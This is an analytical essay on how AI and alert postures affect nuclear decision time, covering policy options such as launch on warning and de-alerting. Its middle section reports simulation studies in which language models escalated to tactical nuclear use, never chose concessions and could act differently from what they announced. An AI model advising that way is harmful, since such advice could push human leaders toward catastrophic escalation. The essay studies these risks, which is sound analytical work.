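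No official public finding yet confirms the shortened checking or the reliance on AI. The Pentagon's own report might resolve both questions, but The Straits Times reported in October that officials intended to withhold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest.

The CNN and Bloomberg accounts conflict slightly. If the platform already contained warnings that the intelligence was old, someone needed to stop and look at them, and the software did not have to detect the problem itself. But staff who trusted Maven to catch such problems may have seen less reason to stop, so both accounts could be true.

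The campaign seems to have used the time AI saved to hit more targets. Having a person check each of 1,000 targets for an hour would have taken 1,000 staff-hours, or about 42 people working around the clock for a day. A large military command could find those people, but only if its schedule allowed time for the checks. Software might do some of the checking. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and one of Bloomberg's sources said it had already found some.

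A president considering a nuclear strike would have far fewer claims to check than the planners of that campaign, and more senior people to check them. He could still make the same mistake if an old record reached him in a confidently worded summary and everyone assumed that someone else, or the software, had verified it.

### Faster opponents

AI could shorten decision windows of hours or days, in which the deadline depends on what the other side does. It cannot shorten a window that depends only on missile flight time, which AI does not reduce.

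Chambers and colleagues describe a North Korean case in which mobile launchers are about to leave their bases. If AI made dispersed launchers easier to find, the president could wait, because he could still strike them after they moved. But North Korean leaders might fire early if they believed that dispersal no longer protected the launchers. The same software would give the president more time to decide and North Korean leaders less, making the crisis less stable.

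In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, credits James Johnson with the argument that AI could destabilise deterrence by shortening the time for decisions and making a rival's reasoning harder to read. No government is publicly known to have acted sooner in a nuclear crisis because a rival had AI. The speed of the Iran campaign makes the fear more plausible, but that was a conventional war against a state without nuclear weapons.

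### Do deadlines change what AI models choose?

A leader short of time would want to know whether an AI system's advice changes as a deadline approaches, but earlier studies did not answer this. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that most of the language models they tested escalated in simulated conflicts, and Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models were more aggressive than human experts in a US–China scenario. Both studies used models that are now well out of date.

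Payne's February 2026 study used three newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played the leader of a nuclear superpower against the other two and a copy of itself, in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave the options scores of up to 1,000 for his analysis, but showed the models only verbal descriptions.

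At least one side made nuclear threats or displays in every game. Claude crossed the threshold for using tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 86% of its appearances, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering.

Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and 12 had a stated deadline. The deadline made the greatest difference to GPT-5.2:

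| | Open-ended games | Games with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2: median highest level of escalation | 175 (nuclear posturing) | 900 (beyond a threat of strategic nuclear attack) |
| GPT-5.2: used tactical nuclear weapons | 17% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2: won against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude: median highest level of escalation | about 850 | about 850 |
| Claude: won against other models | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

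Claude escalated about as far with a deadline as without one, though it won less often with one. Gemini varied considerably in both kinds of game. Therefore, only one of the three models changed dramatically between games with and without deadlines.

The samples are small. GPT-5.2's 17% is one appearance in six, and its 100% is eight out of eight. If the games were independent, chance alone would produce a split this large about three times in a thousand. But Payne did not run the same scenario with and without a deadline. The deadlines came with particular stories, such as a regime fighting for survival, and he acknowledges that he cannot fully separate their effects. He argues that each model behaved consistently enough across scenarios to make the deadline the more likely cause.

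The deadlines also left thinking time unchanged. They fixed the turn on which the game would end, so a model facing a turn-20 deadline had as long to compute its move as one in an open-ended game. With a deadline, a losing player had nothing to gain by waiting. A leader about to lose an option is in a similar position. The result may therefore apply to advice given near the end of a decision window, but it does not show that AI models reason worse in a hurry.

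The simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice at random with a more extreme one, to represent accidents. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because of such a replacement. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Only Gemini chose all-out war, and it did so once.

Failed forecasts may matter more to a leader seeking advice than accurate ones. In a 12-turn game against GPT-5.2, Claude was close to victory on turn 11. GPT-5.2 had not carried out an earlier nuclear threat, and Claude treated this as a possible sign of weakening resolve. Claude forecast that GPT-5.2 would carry out a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic attack and won. Forecasts based on an opponent's conduct early in a crisis may fail near the deadline, when they matter most, and human analysts can make the same mistake.

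### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Payne's models acted as leaders, while *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in a role closer to that of an advisor. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, a company that tests AI models, published the study in August 2026. They asked the models to recommend what a state should do in 151 scenarios written by experts. Half of the scenarios concerned escalation in a crisis, and the rest dealt with arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the state receiving the advice and some of the wording, then gave each model each prompt five times, which produced about 380,000 responses.

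In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended nuclear threats or use ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Zhipu's GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

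The models often changed their answers when asked again. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% the answers included both a nuclear and a non-nuclear option. The researchers ran the models at a setting that leaves some randomness in the output. A less random setting would probably make the answers more consistent without making them more correct.

Jensen and colleagues did not test deadlines as a separate factor. When they added sentences saying that the state's survival was at risk and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response, the share of nuclear answers rose by 8.3 percentage points for the Chinese model DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. It did not change significantly for the other five models. The state receiving the advice mattered more. Models chose nuclear options in 31% of responses when advising North Korea and 10%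 when advising the United States, though some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine.

GPT-5.2, which was tested in both studies, used tactical nuclear weapons in nine of its 14 appearances (64%) in Payne's games but recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of benchmark responses. Repetition explains part of the difference, since a 2% chance on each turn would add up to about 27% over a game of average length, but that is still well below 64%. The rest probably comes from the design of the studies. Payne's games had a winner, an opponent who hit back and a range of limited nuclear strikes to choose from, whereas the benchmark asked for a single recommendation.

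A leader therefore cannot use the two studies to predict how aggressive an AI advisor would be, but the findings are a reason to ask it more than once. The leader could request a recommendation with and without mentioning the deadline, and repeat the question to see whether the answer changes. The computer would respond quickly, but people would need longer to compare the answers.

Neither study included a human leader, so they do not show whether a president would follow the advice, how long he would take to test it, or whether he would decide better with it. The benchmark also has no expert answers for comparison, and its menu left out the options that a leader with a doubtful report might need most, such as consulting allies or asking for more information. Researchers could test this more directly by giving an AI advisor to some of the people in a simulation like Weiner and Kütt's, varying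 the minutes available, and recording who notices a planted error.

### Would a leader consult one at all?

Sceptics make a good case that the question is remote because no leader would hand a nuclear decision to a machine. Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of nuclear use. A president does not have to ask even the human advisers on the call for their views. With seven minutes left and a book of prepared strikes in front of him, he would have little reason to consult a language model.

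AI can affect a decision without making it. Staff may use it to write the summary a leader reads or to draft his options, and he may never learn which parts came from a model. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that humans kept the final authority over what to attack in Iran, and the reporting on Minab doesn't contradict him. If Bloomberg's sources are right, people kept that authority but left some of the checking to software.

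The sceptics are probably right about the last minutes before an impact, when a leader would hardly have time to consult a new advisor. Their argument is weaker for a crisis that lasts days, when staffs write long assessments and leaders ask for second opinions. Analysts already use AI systems for similar work in conventional war.

### A consultation step by step

A leader might ask an AI advisor whether a reported attack is real and how to respond. A careful consultation would have five steps: asking the question, reading the answer, having staff trace its key claims to the evidence, consulting a second system or a dissenting advisor, and discussing the choice.

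The durations in the table are illustrative assumptions. The shortest version allows two minutes to receive and read one page. It allows six minutes for tracing, because officers took about that long to dismiss the 1979 alarm using satellite data.

| Step | Shortest complete version | What fits in 6 minutes | What fits in 6 hours | What fits in 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose the question | 1 min | 1 min | 15 min | 2 h |
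| Get and read the answer | 2 min | 2 min | 30 min | 4 h |
| Trace key claims to the evidence | 6 min | no time | 2 h 30 min | 24 h |
| Hear a second system or a dissenting adviser | 3 min | 3 min | 1 h | 12 h |
| Discuss | 5 min | no time | 1 h | 6 h |
| **Total** | **17 min** | **6 min** | **5 h 15 min** | **48 h** |

A leader who has six minutes to decide has three left after reading the AI's answer. That is enough time to hear another view, but not to trace the claims to their sources or discuss anything. A second opinion is much less useful when its sources can't be traced. For example, two AI systems that drew on the same outdated record of the school in Minab could both have called it a military site. A human adviser with separate knowledge would be more useful, if he were already on the line.

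Asking an AI advisor for a longer answer adds to the time a leader needs. Payne's models wrote about 780,000 words, or nearly 1,200 for each side on each turn. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, a leader would need about five minutes to read one model's reasoning about one move.

Six hours is enough time for all the steps. Staff can call the analysts who wrote the original reports, look for a newer photograph, and ask the model the same question several times to compare its answers. Completing every step leaves 45 minutes for sending orders or for a call that takes longer than expected.

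In three days, the leader can also seek evidence that did not exist when he consulted the AI advisor. A satellite can pass over the site again, or a diplomat can ask another government a question. In June 1980, NORAD's computer fault recurred after three days. Advisers can also write competing plans and criticise them, as Kennedy's did in 1962, and everyone still has the remaining 24 hours to sleep.

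On Blair's timeline, a president who wanted to launch the silo missiles before Russian warheads arrived would have seven minutes, but even the shortest complete consultation would take 17. Staff could cut that to 14 by tracing the claims while he listened to the second view. If AI also saved the full three minutes on warning, he would have ten minutes, still four too few.

Leaders in India and Pakistan would have less than the six minutes in the table to decide, because detecting the missile and sending an order also take up some of its flight time. The regional war that Chambers and colleagues consider most likely could leave enough time for the six-hour version, and perhaps for the three-day one. The enemy could also use that time to strengthen its position or strike again.

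## Could nuclear states give up launching on warning?

In Blair's timeline, a president has seven to ten minutes to decide, but that deadline applies only if he wants to fire the silo missiles before Russian warheads reach them. Giving up that aim would remove the deadline without altering or building any missiles. The objection is that this could weaken deterrence, because an enemy who expected the United States to wait might be more tempted to strike.

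### Policy in Washington, Moscow and Beijing

The US government keeps the option of launch on warning but says it does not rely on it. Its latest formal policy documents are the Nuclear Posture Review of late 2022 and the guidance on using nuclear weapons that the Pentagon updated in 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026). The Biden administration wrote in the 2022 review that US forces could launch during an attack but that it counted on their ability to withstand one. Chambers and colleagues found the same position under several earlier administrations.

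The United States is unlikely to conduct a new formal Nuclear Posture Review soon. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told the Senate in March 2026 that the first Trump administration's 2018 review was sufficient (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*, 2026). He is leading a less formal "nuclear strategy review" instead. *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026) reports that it will recommend more options for limited nuclear strikes.

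Colby also wants to give less priority to damage limitation, the requirement that US forces be able to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before it can use them. That would remove one reason for having missiles that can fire within minutes, but it would not by itself end launch on warning, which is meant to save American missiles from destruction.

Russian policy is more explicit. The doctrine that President Vladimir Putin approved in November 2024 lists reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies among the conditions under which Russia might use nuclear weapons. This permits launch on warning without requiring it. In *How to Avert a Nuclear War* (2015), James Cartwright, a former head of US Strategic Command, and Vladimir Dvorkin, who once ran the research institute of Russia's missile forces, pointed out that neither the Soviet Union nor Russia had ever said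 outright that it would ride out an attack. They added that the emphasis on mobile missiles and submarines nevertheless implied a similar reliance on retaliating afterwards.

Russian leaders would also have less time. Russia's last working satellites for detecting American launches had failed in late 2014, so it had to rely on ground radars, which could detect a missile only 10 to 15 minutes into its flight. Cartwright and Dvorkin estimated that a missile fired from a submarine in the Norwegian Sea would give Moscow 10 minutes to respond, about half the time American leaders could expect. Russia began launching replacement satellites later in 2015.

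China long kept a small force and planned to retaliate after absorbing an attack. It has since built hundreds of missile silos and is improving its warning satellites and radars. The Pentagon's annual reports on Chinese forces describe a move towards "early warning counterstrike", in which China would fire before the attacking warheads landed. IntelliNews' *Pentagon drafts new nuclear strategy weighing tactical weapons against Russia, China*, citing the Arms Control Association, reports that outside analysts also think China's faster warning and command systems could support launch on warning for the silo missiles. China still pledges never to use nuclear weapons first, but it would break that pledge by mistake if it launched on a false warning.

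### Three ways to give it up

A president could change the procedure privately by telling Strategic Command to stop planning launches that depend on warning alone, while leaving the public position vague. When a warning came, he would send bombers into the air, move himself or the vice president to safety, and wait to see whether anything landed. He would keep his sole authority to order a launch, so he could still break his own rule, but the officers briefing him would no longer be counting down to a launch deadline.

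Chambers and colleagues consider giving up launch on warning in secret, and see a significant risk that adversaries would learn of the change. A secret change would also do nothing to reassure Russian planners, who would still expect an American launch within minutes.

The president could announce the rule instead. Cartwright and Dvorkin wanted the American and Russian presidents to do this together, and to end exercises in which crews practise launching on early-warning data. They accepted that neither side could yet fully verify the other's restraint, and proposed leaving detailed checks until relations improved.

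In the strictest form of public renunciation, a government promises to retaliate only after a nuclear weapon has exploded on its territory. This helps protect against false warnings, such as those caused by a faulty computer chip, because the United States has separate sensors for detecting explosions. But a president could still face a deadline for launching missiles before they were destroyed in their silos. Suppose missiles from a nearby submarine landed at minute 15 and long-range missiles aimed at the silos landed at minute 27. A president who waited for the first explosion would have 12 minutes before the silos were destroyed. Sending the order and launching all the missiles would take 10 minutes, leaving two minutes to decide. To remove this deadline, the government would also have to promise not to launch between the first explosion and the strike on the silos.

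James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who commanded NORAD and later served as vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, proposes a third approach, "decide under attack", in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (2019). The president could respond to a warning with an order that takes effect a few hours later. Submarines, bombers that had taken off at once, and any surviving silo missiles would carry it out. If the warning proved false, the president would cancel the order. If the attack was real and he survived, he could change the order to fit what he had learned. If he died, the forces would carry out the original order. The president could still launch immediately if he was certain of the attack.

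Winnefeld worries that a president may doubt a real attack and fail to respond, or believe a false one and fire missiles that nobody can call back. After watching many exercises, he thinks it highly likely that a president would be unsure whether a warning was real. The delayed order would let a president act on a warning he only half believed.

The president would still have to give the order before an attack killed him or cut his communications, but he would no longer need to leave seven minutes for crews to unlock and fire the silo missiles. On Blair's timeline, his deadline would move from minute 17 to minute 24, giving him 14 minutes to decide instead of seven. He would then have hours to change his mind. If a submarine missile hit Washington at minute 15, he would have only two minutes to decide, or seven if officers had reached him at the earliest possible moment.

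| | President's choices during the warning | President's choices afterwards | What an enemy would expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present policy | Launch at once or wait | Retaliate with what survives | A launch within minutes is possible |
| Private change | Wait | Retaliate with what survives | The same, unless the secret gets out |
| Public renunciation | Wait | Retaliate with what survives | The president has promised to wait |
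| Decide under attack | Launch at once, wait, or order a later response | Cancel, change or confirm the order | A response may come even if the president dies |

Winnefeld's scheme depends on a cancellation reaching every submarine. Submarines at sea listen for broadcasts but seldom transmit, so headquarters might not know which crews had received the message. After a false alarm the communications would be undamaged, so officers could repeat the cancellation for hours. Winnefeld concludes that the scheme could cause a mistaken strike only if the president gave the order on a false warning and, at the same time, either the whole command system was lost or the president was lost with no successor at hand. He considers the odds minuscule.

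Two other risks seem more likely. A president who believes he can take an order back may give it more readily. During a false alarm, Russian officers would see American bombers take off for no reason they knew of, and might conclude that the United States was about to attack.

### The case for prompt launch

Chambers and colleagues recommend keeping the ability to launch promptly. They are most concerned with a disarming strike, an attempt to destroy so much of a country's nuclear force that it has little left to retaliate with. They think prompt launch helps deter such a strike because a Russian planner could not be confident that the American missiles would still be in their silos. They do not assess Winnefeld's proposal, which he published three months after they delivered their report.

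They also argue that it makes the American response less predictable. Before attacking on that scale, Russian leaders would want to believe they could persuade the United States to back down afterwards. A president with minutes to decide and hundreds of missiles ready to fire might launch before they could try.

In this second argument, the haste that might frighten Russia is the same haste that might lead a president to act on a false alarm. The economist Thomas Schelling called this kind of danger a "threat that leaves something to chance". If it deters, then making a mistaken launch less likely weakens deterrence somewhat, and anyone who counts that deterrence as a benefit also has to count the risk of a mistaken launch that produces it.

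The first argument is weaker if Russia already expects a disarming strike to fail. Chambers and colleagues themselves think Russia would almost certainly be unable to destroy a large portion of US nuclear forces unless it became dramatically better at finding submarines. In that case, prompt launch would add uncertainty to an attack that was already suicidal. It works better as insurance in case submarines become easier to find. They also worry that allies might take a public renunciation as a sign that the United States was less willing to defend them.

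Part of their objection applies to a broader proposal than giving up launch on warning. They assess giving up prompt nuclear use in "some or all" short decision windows, which could rule out a quick response in a regional war or a strike on North Korean launchers about to disperse. A president could give up launch on warning and keep both options.

Cartwright and Dvorkin answered the deterrence objection in one sentence, writing that a joint decision would not destabilise deterrence because both countries have forces designed to withstand a first strike, which guarantees retaliation. *U.S. and Russian Generals Call for Reducing the Risk*, a Union of Concerned Scientists commentary published by Common Dreams, took the generals to mean that the threat of retaliation after an attack was "more than enough to deter". It also urged President Barack Obama to take the first step alone, which the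 generals had not proposed. The generals gave no figures for the forces that would survive a first strike, but public estimates allow a rough calculation.

### How many warheads would survive?

In 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that tracks nuclear arsenals, estimated that the United States had about 400 warheads on silo missiles, 970 on submarine missiles and 300 at bomber bases. Suppose Russia attacks without warning, fires two warheads at each silo and destroys 90% of the silo missiles. Suppose also that a third of the American submarines are in port and Russia destroys them, along with every bomber.

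The same group estimated that Russia had about 870 warheads on land-based missiles, 640 on submarine missiles and 200 at bomber bases. Russia does not publish how many of its land-based warheads are in silos, but counts of missile types suggest that about two-fifths are, with the rest on mobile launchers. Chambers and colleagues note that in peacetime Russia keeps most of its mobile missiles in garrison and most of its missile submarines in port, and infer that Moscow is not particularly worried about a surprise attack.

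The table assumes that in a surprise attack on Russia, one in five mobile launchers is out of its garrison and one in four submarines is at sea. After a period of tension, those shares rise to four in five launchers and three in four submarines. In both cases, the table assumes that everything in a garrison or port is destroyed and that Russia loses the same share of its silos as the United States does. The shares are illustrative, and the results are rounded.

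| Warheads | US total | US survivors, surprise attack | Russian total | Russian survivors, surprise attack | Russian survivors, after dispersal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silo missiles | 400 | 40 | 350 | 35 | 35 |
| Mobile missiles | 0 | 0 | 520 | 105 | 415 |
| Submarines | 970 | 650 | 640 | 160 | 480 |
| Bombers | 300 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1,670** | **690** | **1,710** | **300** | **930** |

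The United States would have 690 warheads left. If the president had launched the silo missiles on warning, he could have used another 360, about half as many again. Russia would have used 800 warheads to destroy those 360, nearly all the warheads on its land-based missiles. Many of the American submarine warheads have a yield of about 90 kilotons, six times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

Whether 690 warheads are enough depends on what they are for. A threat to destroy Russia's cities and industry would need far fewer. A president who wanted to limit damage by finding and destroying Russia's remaining nuclear weapons might want every warhead available, so a smaller role for damage limitation would also make waiting more acceptable.

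The number of surviving warheads depends far more on the submarines than on the silos. If the attack destroyed every silo missile, 650 warheads would remain. If Russia could sink half of the submarines at sea, the total would drop to 365, and launching the silo missiles on warning would roughly double the American response. That possibility supports the argument for keeping launch on warning as insurance, although better protection for submarines would also insure against it.

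Russia would lose more by waiting. After a surprise attack, it would have 300 warheads left. Launching on warning could save another 730, more than tripling the response, provided that crews could also fire the mobile missiles from their garages in time. If Russia had already dispersed its forces, it could expect to keep 930 warheads, and launching on warning would increase that number by less than half. Russian leaders can therefore make waiting tolerable by dispersing launchers and submarines during a crisis, though Washington might mistake the movement for preparation to attack.

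New START, the last treaty limiting the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads, counting each bomber as one warhead. Both governments may now load more warheads onto their existing missiles, though the treaty's expiry did not itself add any.

Where nuclear states put extra warheads would affect the value of launching on warning. If the United States put a second warhead on every silo missile, the same 800 Russian warheads would destroy 720 American ones instead of 360. The number surviving would rise only from 690 to 730, and launching before the attack arrived would double the size of the American response. The silos would be a more attractive target, and the president would have more reason to launch quickly. Putting an extra warhead on each of the roughly 160 missiles aboard submarines at sea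 would add about 160 surviving warheads without making the silos more attractive to attack.

Russia could also increase the number of warheads on its land-based missiles to perhaps 1,250. It could then aim two at every American silo and have about 450 left on land, compared with 70 now. Cartwright and Dvorkin had expected the two countries to carry out an agreement on launch on warning within the framework of New START, which no longer exists.

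### Making it safe to wait

Surviving warheads deter an attack only if someone can order their use. Winnefeld notes that if the president died before acting, getting a usable decision from a successor would be very difficult.

Chambers and colleagues therefore give command and control high priority. They recommend several separate communication routes and alternate command centres on the ground, in the air or at sea that can keep working for an extended period after an attack. This is difficult because most of the American command network also serves conventional forces, so an enemy would probably have been attacking it for some time before anyone used a nuclear weapon.

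Launch on warning has the same problem. According to the study, the satellites and radars should work well against a ballistic missile attack in peacetime, but would probably be degraded by the time Russia was most likely to try a disarming strike, well into a war. The president would then have only minutes to decide, using information from damaged sensors. If he planned to wait, he would depend less on those sensors but would still need the communications.

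States can also make their forces harder to destroy. The United States can send more submarines to sea in a crisis and return bombers to alert. The Obama administration considered a mobile land-based missile to increase decision time, but chose to replace the existing silo missile. Chambers and colleagues suggest designing the replacement so that a mobile version remains possible. They concede that this could be disruptive and costly, and that mobile missiles are politically unpopular in the United States.

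Britain has no silo missiles, and at least one of its four missile submarines is always at sea, so it has nothing to gain by launching on warning. Each new prime minister handwrites a letter to the commander of each submarine, with instructions to follow if an attack has destroyed the British government. These letters of last resort stay in a safe on board, and officials destroy them unopened when the prime minister leaves office. The options reportedly include retaliating, not retaliating, leaving the decision to the commander, and placing the submarine under an ally's command.

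The prime minister makes this decision in peacetime and can take days over it, but does not know who will attack or why. An enemy cannot count on preventing retaliation by killing the government. But a submarine commander would have to decide, with very little information, whether the government still existed.

### Perimeter and the dangers of delegation

The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system for the same purpose, called Perimeter and known in the West as Dead Hand. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how it worked. Once someone had switched it on, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and found that the communications link to the leadership was dead, it gave an officer in a protected bunker the authority to launch. The system may still exist in some form.

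*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) calls Perimeter fundamentally defensive, because its purpose was to guarantee retaliation even if a first strike killed the leadership. Some accounts, including Nicholas Thompson's 2009 article in *Wired*, say its designers also wanted to reduce the pressure to launch hastily. A Soviet leader with a doubtful warning could switch the system on and wait, knowing that someone would retaliate if he died. These accounts rest largely on the recollections of former insiders, so they are better evidence of how the system could have been used than of what its designers intended.

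Perimeter and Winnefeld's proposal, decide under attack, would both let a leader wait without fear that his death would prevent a response. They differ in who makes the final choice. Under Winnefeld's proposal, the forces would carry out an order that the president himself gave after receiving a warning. Under Perimeter, the leader decided only to activate the system, and an officer would have chosen whether to launch. That officer might have known little more than that something had exploded and Moscow was not answering, which could also happen in a nuclear accident during a communications failure.

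The United States, like the Soviet Union, delegated launch authority. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) point out in *Out of the Loop* that presidents from Dwight Eisenhower to Ronald Reagan gave commanders authority to use nuclear weapons in some circumstances. Allowing more people to launch makes it harder for an enemy to prevent retaliation, but it also makes it more likely that someone will launch without good reason.

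Full automation would remove even the officer in the bunker from the launch decision. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States might need an automated response system because stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons were reducing its warning time. Such a system might still deter a sudden attack on the leadership, but it would leave no time for a human decision.

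Schwartz and Horowitz list several ways automation could go wrong. Software can fail in conditions its designers did not foresee, as in the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019. Two nuclear-armed states have never fought a nuclear war, so there are no real data from one to train or test a system on. Staff may trust a computer too much to question it. An enemy might also hack the system. In a series of war games that Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran with officers, officials and academics, players were often willing to attack an opponent's nuclear command network through a computer vulnerability. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups that could exploit such a vulnerability launched a nuclear attack.

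A computer can make a crisis worse without controlling any weapons. The Soviet Union used a program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike, and fed it selective data that tended to confirm what officials already believed. According to a 1990 US intelligence review, the program's bias contributed to the scare of 1983, when Soviet forces raised their readiness during a NATO exercise.

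Governments have made some commitments against automated launch. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* cites a provision in the 2025 US defence act that calls for keeping a human in the loop, and a 2024 understanding between President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping that AI should never have authority to start a nuclear launch. But the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* reports that the major nuclear states have not agreed on definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations and are not discussing how to enforce the principle.

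These commitments also do not give leaders more time to decide. A president who has seven minutes to act on a computer's assessment still counts as a human in the loop. For this reason, the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls for both a formal commitment to human control and a move away from postures that require prompt retaliation.

### Are automated threats more credible?

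A government might accept the dangers of automation if automation made its threats more believable. A nuclear threat against another nuclear power is hard to believe because carrying it out would invite destruction. That prospect won't deter a computer unless somebody programs it to take the consequences into account, so a leader who hands the decision to a machine may convince an opponent that he cannot back down. Schwartz and Horowitz group launch on warning with this kind of tactic.

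Three survey experiments in Britain tested the idea. Participants read a scenario set in 2030, in which Russia has invaded Estonia. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon against NATO targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, humans decide whether to launch. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically when Russian sensors detect a NATO attack, and British and American intelligence agencies confirm that the system is on.

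The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 members of the public, about half of whom read each version. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060. It left out sentences stating outright that Putin or a computer would make the final decision, because they might have exaggerated the contrast. The third, in October 2024, had 117 members of Parliament, who read both versions in random order.

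| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | Members of Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry it out | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Support for defying it | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| Estimated chance of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

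In the first experiment, 20% of those who read the automated version strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 10.9% of those who read the non-automated version, but more than 40% of each group supported defying it. Participants had first read a version in which Putin only warned NATO vaguely, and 35% thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored him. That rose to 56% after they read an explicit nuclear threat, whether automated or not.

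The answers from politicians are the most relevant but the least clear. Politicians were less willing to defy a threat if it was automated, yet they did not think Russia was any more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they may have felt less sure of their estimates because nobody can bargain with a computer, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The difference was only 0.18 points on a seven-point scale of support, and the researchers call the effects modest and somewhat inconsistent.

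Participants also knew for certain that the automated system existed. A real government would find it hard to prove to an enemy that it had such a system, because it would be unlikely to reveal the code and would have an incentive to bluff.

In the scenario, an aggressor threatens to use nuclear weapons first, which is the kind of threat people doubt. Retaliation after a massive nuclear attack is already much easier to believe, so the experiments give little reason to think that a country giving up launch on warning would need to automate its retaliation to remain credible. They do suggest why a government might automate a threat for coercion, but the machine in the scenario would launch on warning with nobody present to question the sensors.

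### The time gained and the price

The United States would lose little deterrence by giving up launching on warning. As long as its submarines and communications survive, the option only adds warheads to a response that would already be devastating. Russia would lose more, at least until it had dispersed its forces, so it has more reason to refuse a joint commitment to give up the option.

Winnefeld's proposal gives up the least deterrence because an enemy would still have to fear an immediate launch. But because an immediate launch remains possible, the proposal does not stop a president who is wrongly certain of an attack from ordering one. A state that publicly promised not to launch on warning could break its promise at once if its missiles remained ready to fire, so an enemy might not find the promise very reassuring or see it as much of a sign of weakness. The promise could still give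 a president who kept it more time to decide, whether or not anyone else believed it.

| | Time gained | Situation | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private change | Hours instead of about ten minutes, if command survives | A reported missile attack, real or false | Up to 360 US warheads lost in a real attack; little deterrence lost unless the change leaks |
| Public renunciation | The same | The same, and for Russian leaders too if Moscow joins | The same warheads; an attacker could expect to find the missiles in their silos, and allies might worry |
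| Decide under attack | 14 minutes instead of seven for the first order, then a few hours to cancel it | A reported attack that the president doubts | The same warheads if he delays; a small risk that a cancellation fails |

None of the three would give a president more time in the regional war that Chambers and colleagues consider most likely, where he would already have hours or days to decide.

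## Would de-alerting missiles add decision time or start a race?

A leader who promised not to launch on warning could break that promise within minutes, so advocates of de-alerting propose physical or procedural changes that would make weapons take longer to launch. The delay would prevent even a leader who was wrongly certain of an attack from firing before the mistake came to light.

*De-alerting and De-activating Strategic Nuclear Weapons* (Karas, 2001), a study for the American weapons laboratory Sandia, distinguishes de-alerting from deactivation. A government de-alerts missiles that it still counts on in a war and expects to make ready again, and deactivates those it no longer needs and plans to scrap.

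Karas compares the nuclear powers to two gunslingers at a poker table. If both are wearing guns, each may feel he has to be ready to draw first. If they have left their guns with the barkeeper, they can still fetch them and fight, but they will have had time to consider whether the quarrel is worth dying for. Critics of de-alerting worry about a race to put missiles back on alert, because the side that finishes first could attack the other.

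### Ways to slow a missile

The simplest proposals use a safety switch in the missile silo. Brown and Lewis explain that pinning the switch open cuts the missile off from outside launch signals, so a crew would have to visit the silo before anyone could fire it. In *De-Alerting of U.S. Nuclear Forces*, a critique from the Livermore weapons laboratory, Bailey and Barish (1998) estimate that crews could reverse this within hours. Reversing it across a whole force would probably take longer, since the US Air Force needed a few days to set such switches on 450 missiles in 1991. Inspectors could visit a sample of silos to check the switches, which satellites cannot see, but Karas doubts the inspectors could rule out a hidden backup unless they knew the missile's design in detail.

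Crews could instead remove a part from each missile. They might be able to reinstall a battery within hours, while a guidance set could take as long to reinstall as a warhead. Bailey and Barish object that missiles might not work properly when crews restored the power, just as light bulbs tend to fail when switched on. If crews had to open the silo lids to reinstall the part, sensors on the lids could reveal a large re-alerting effort.

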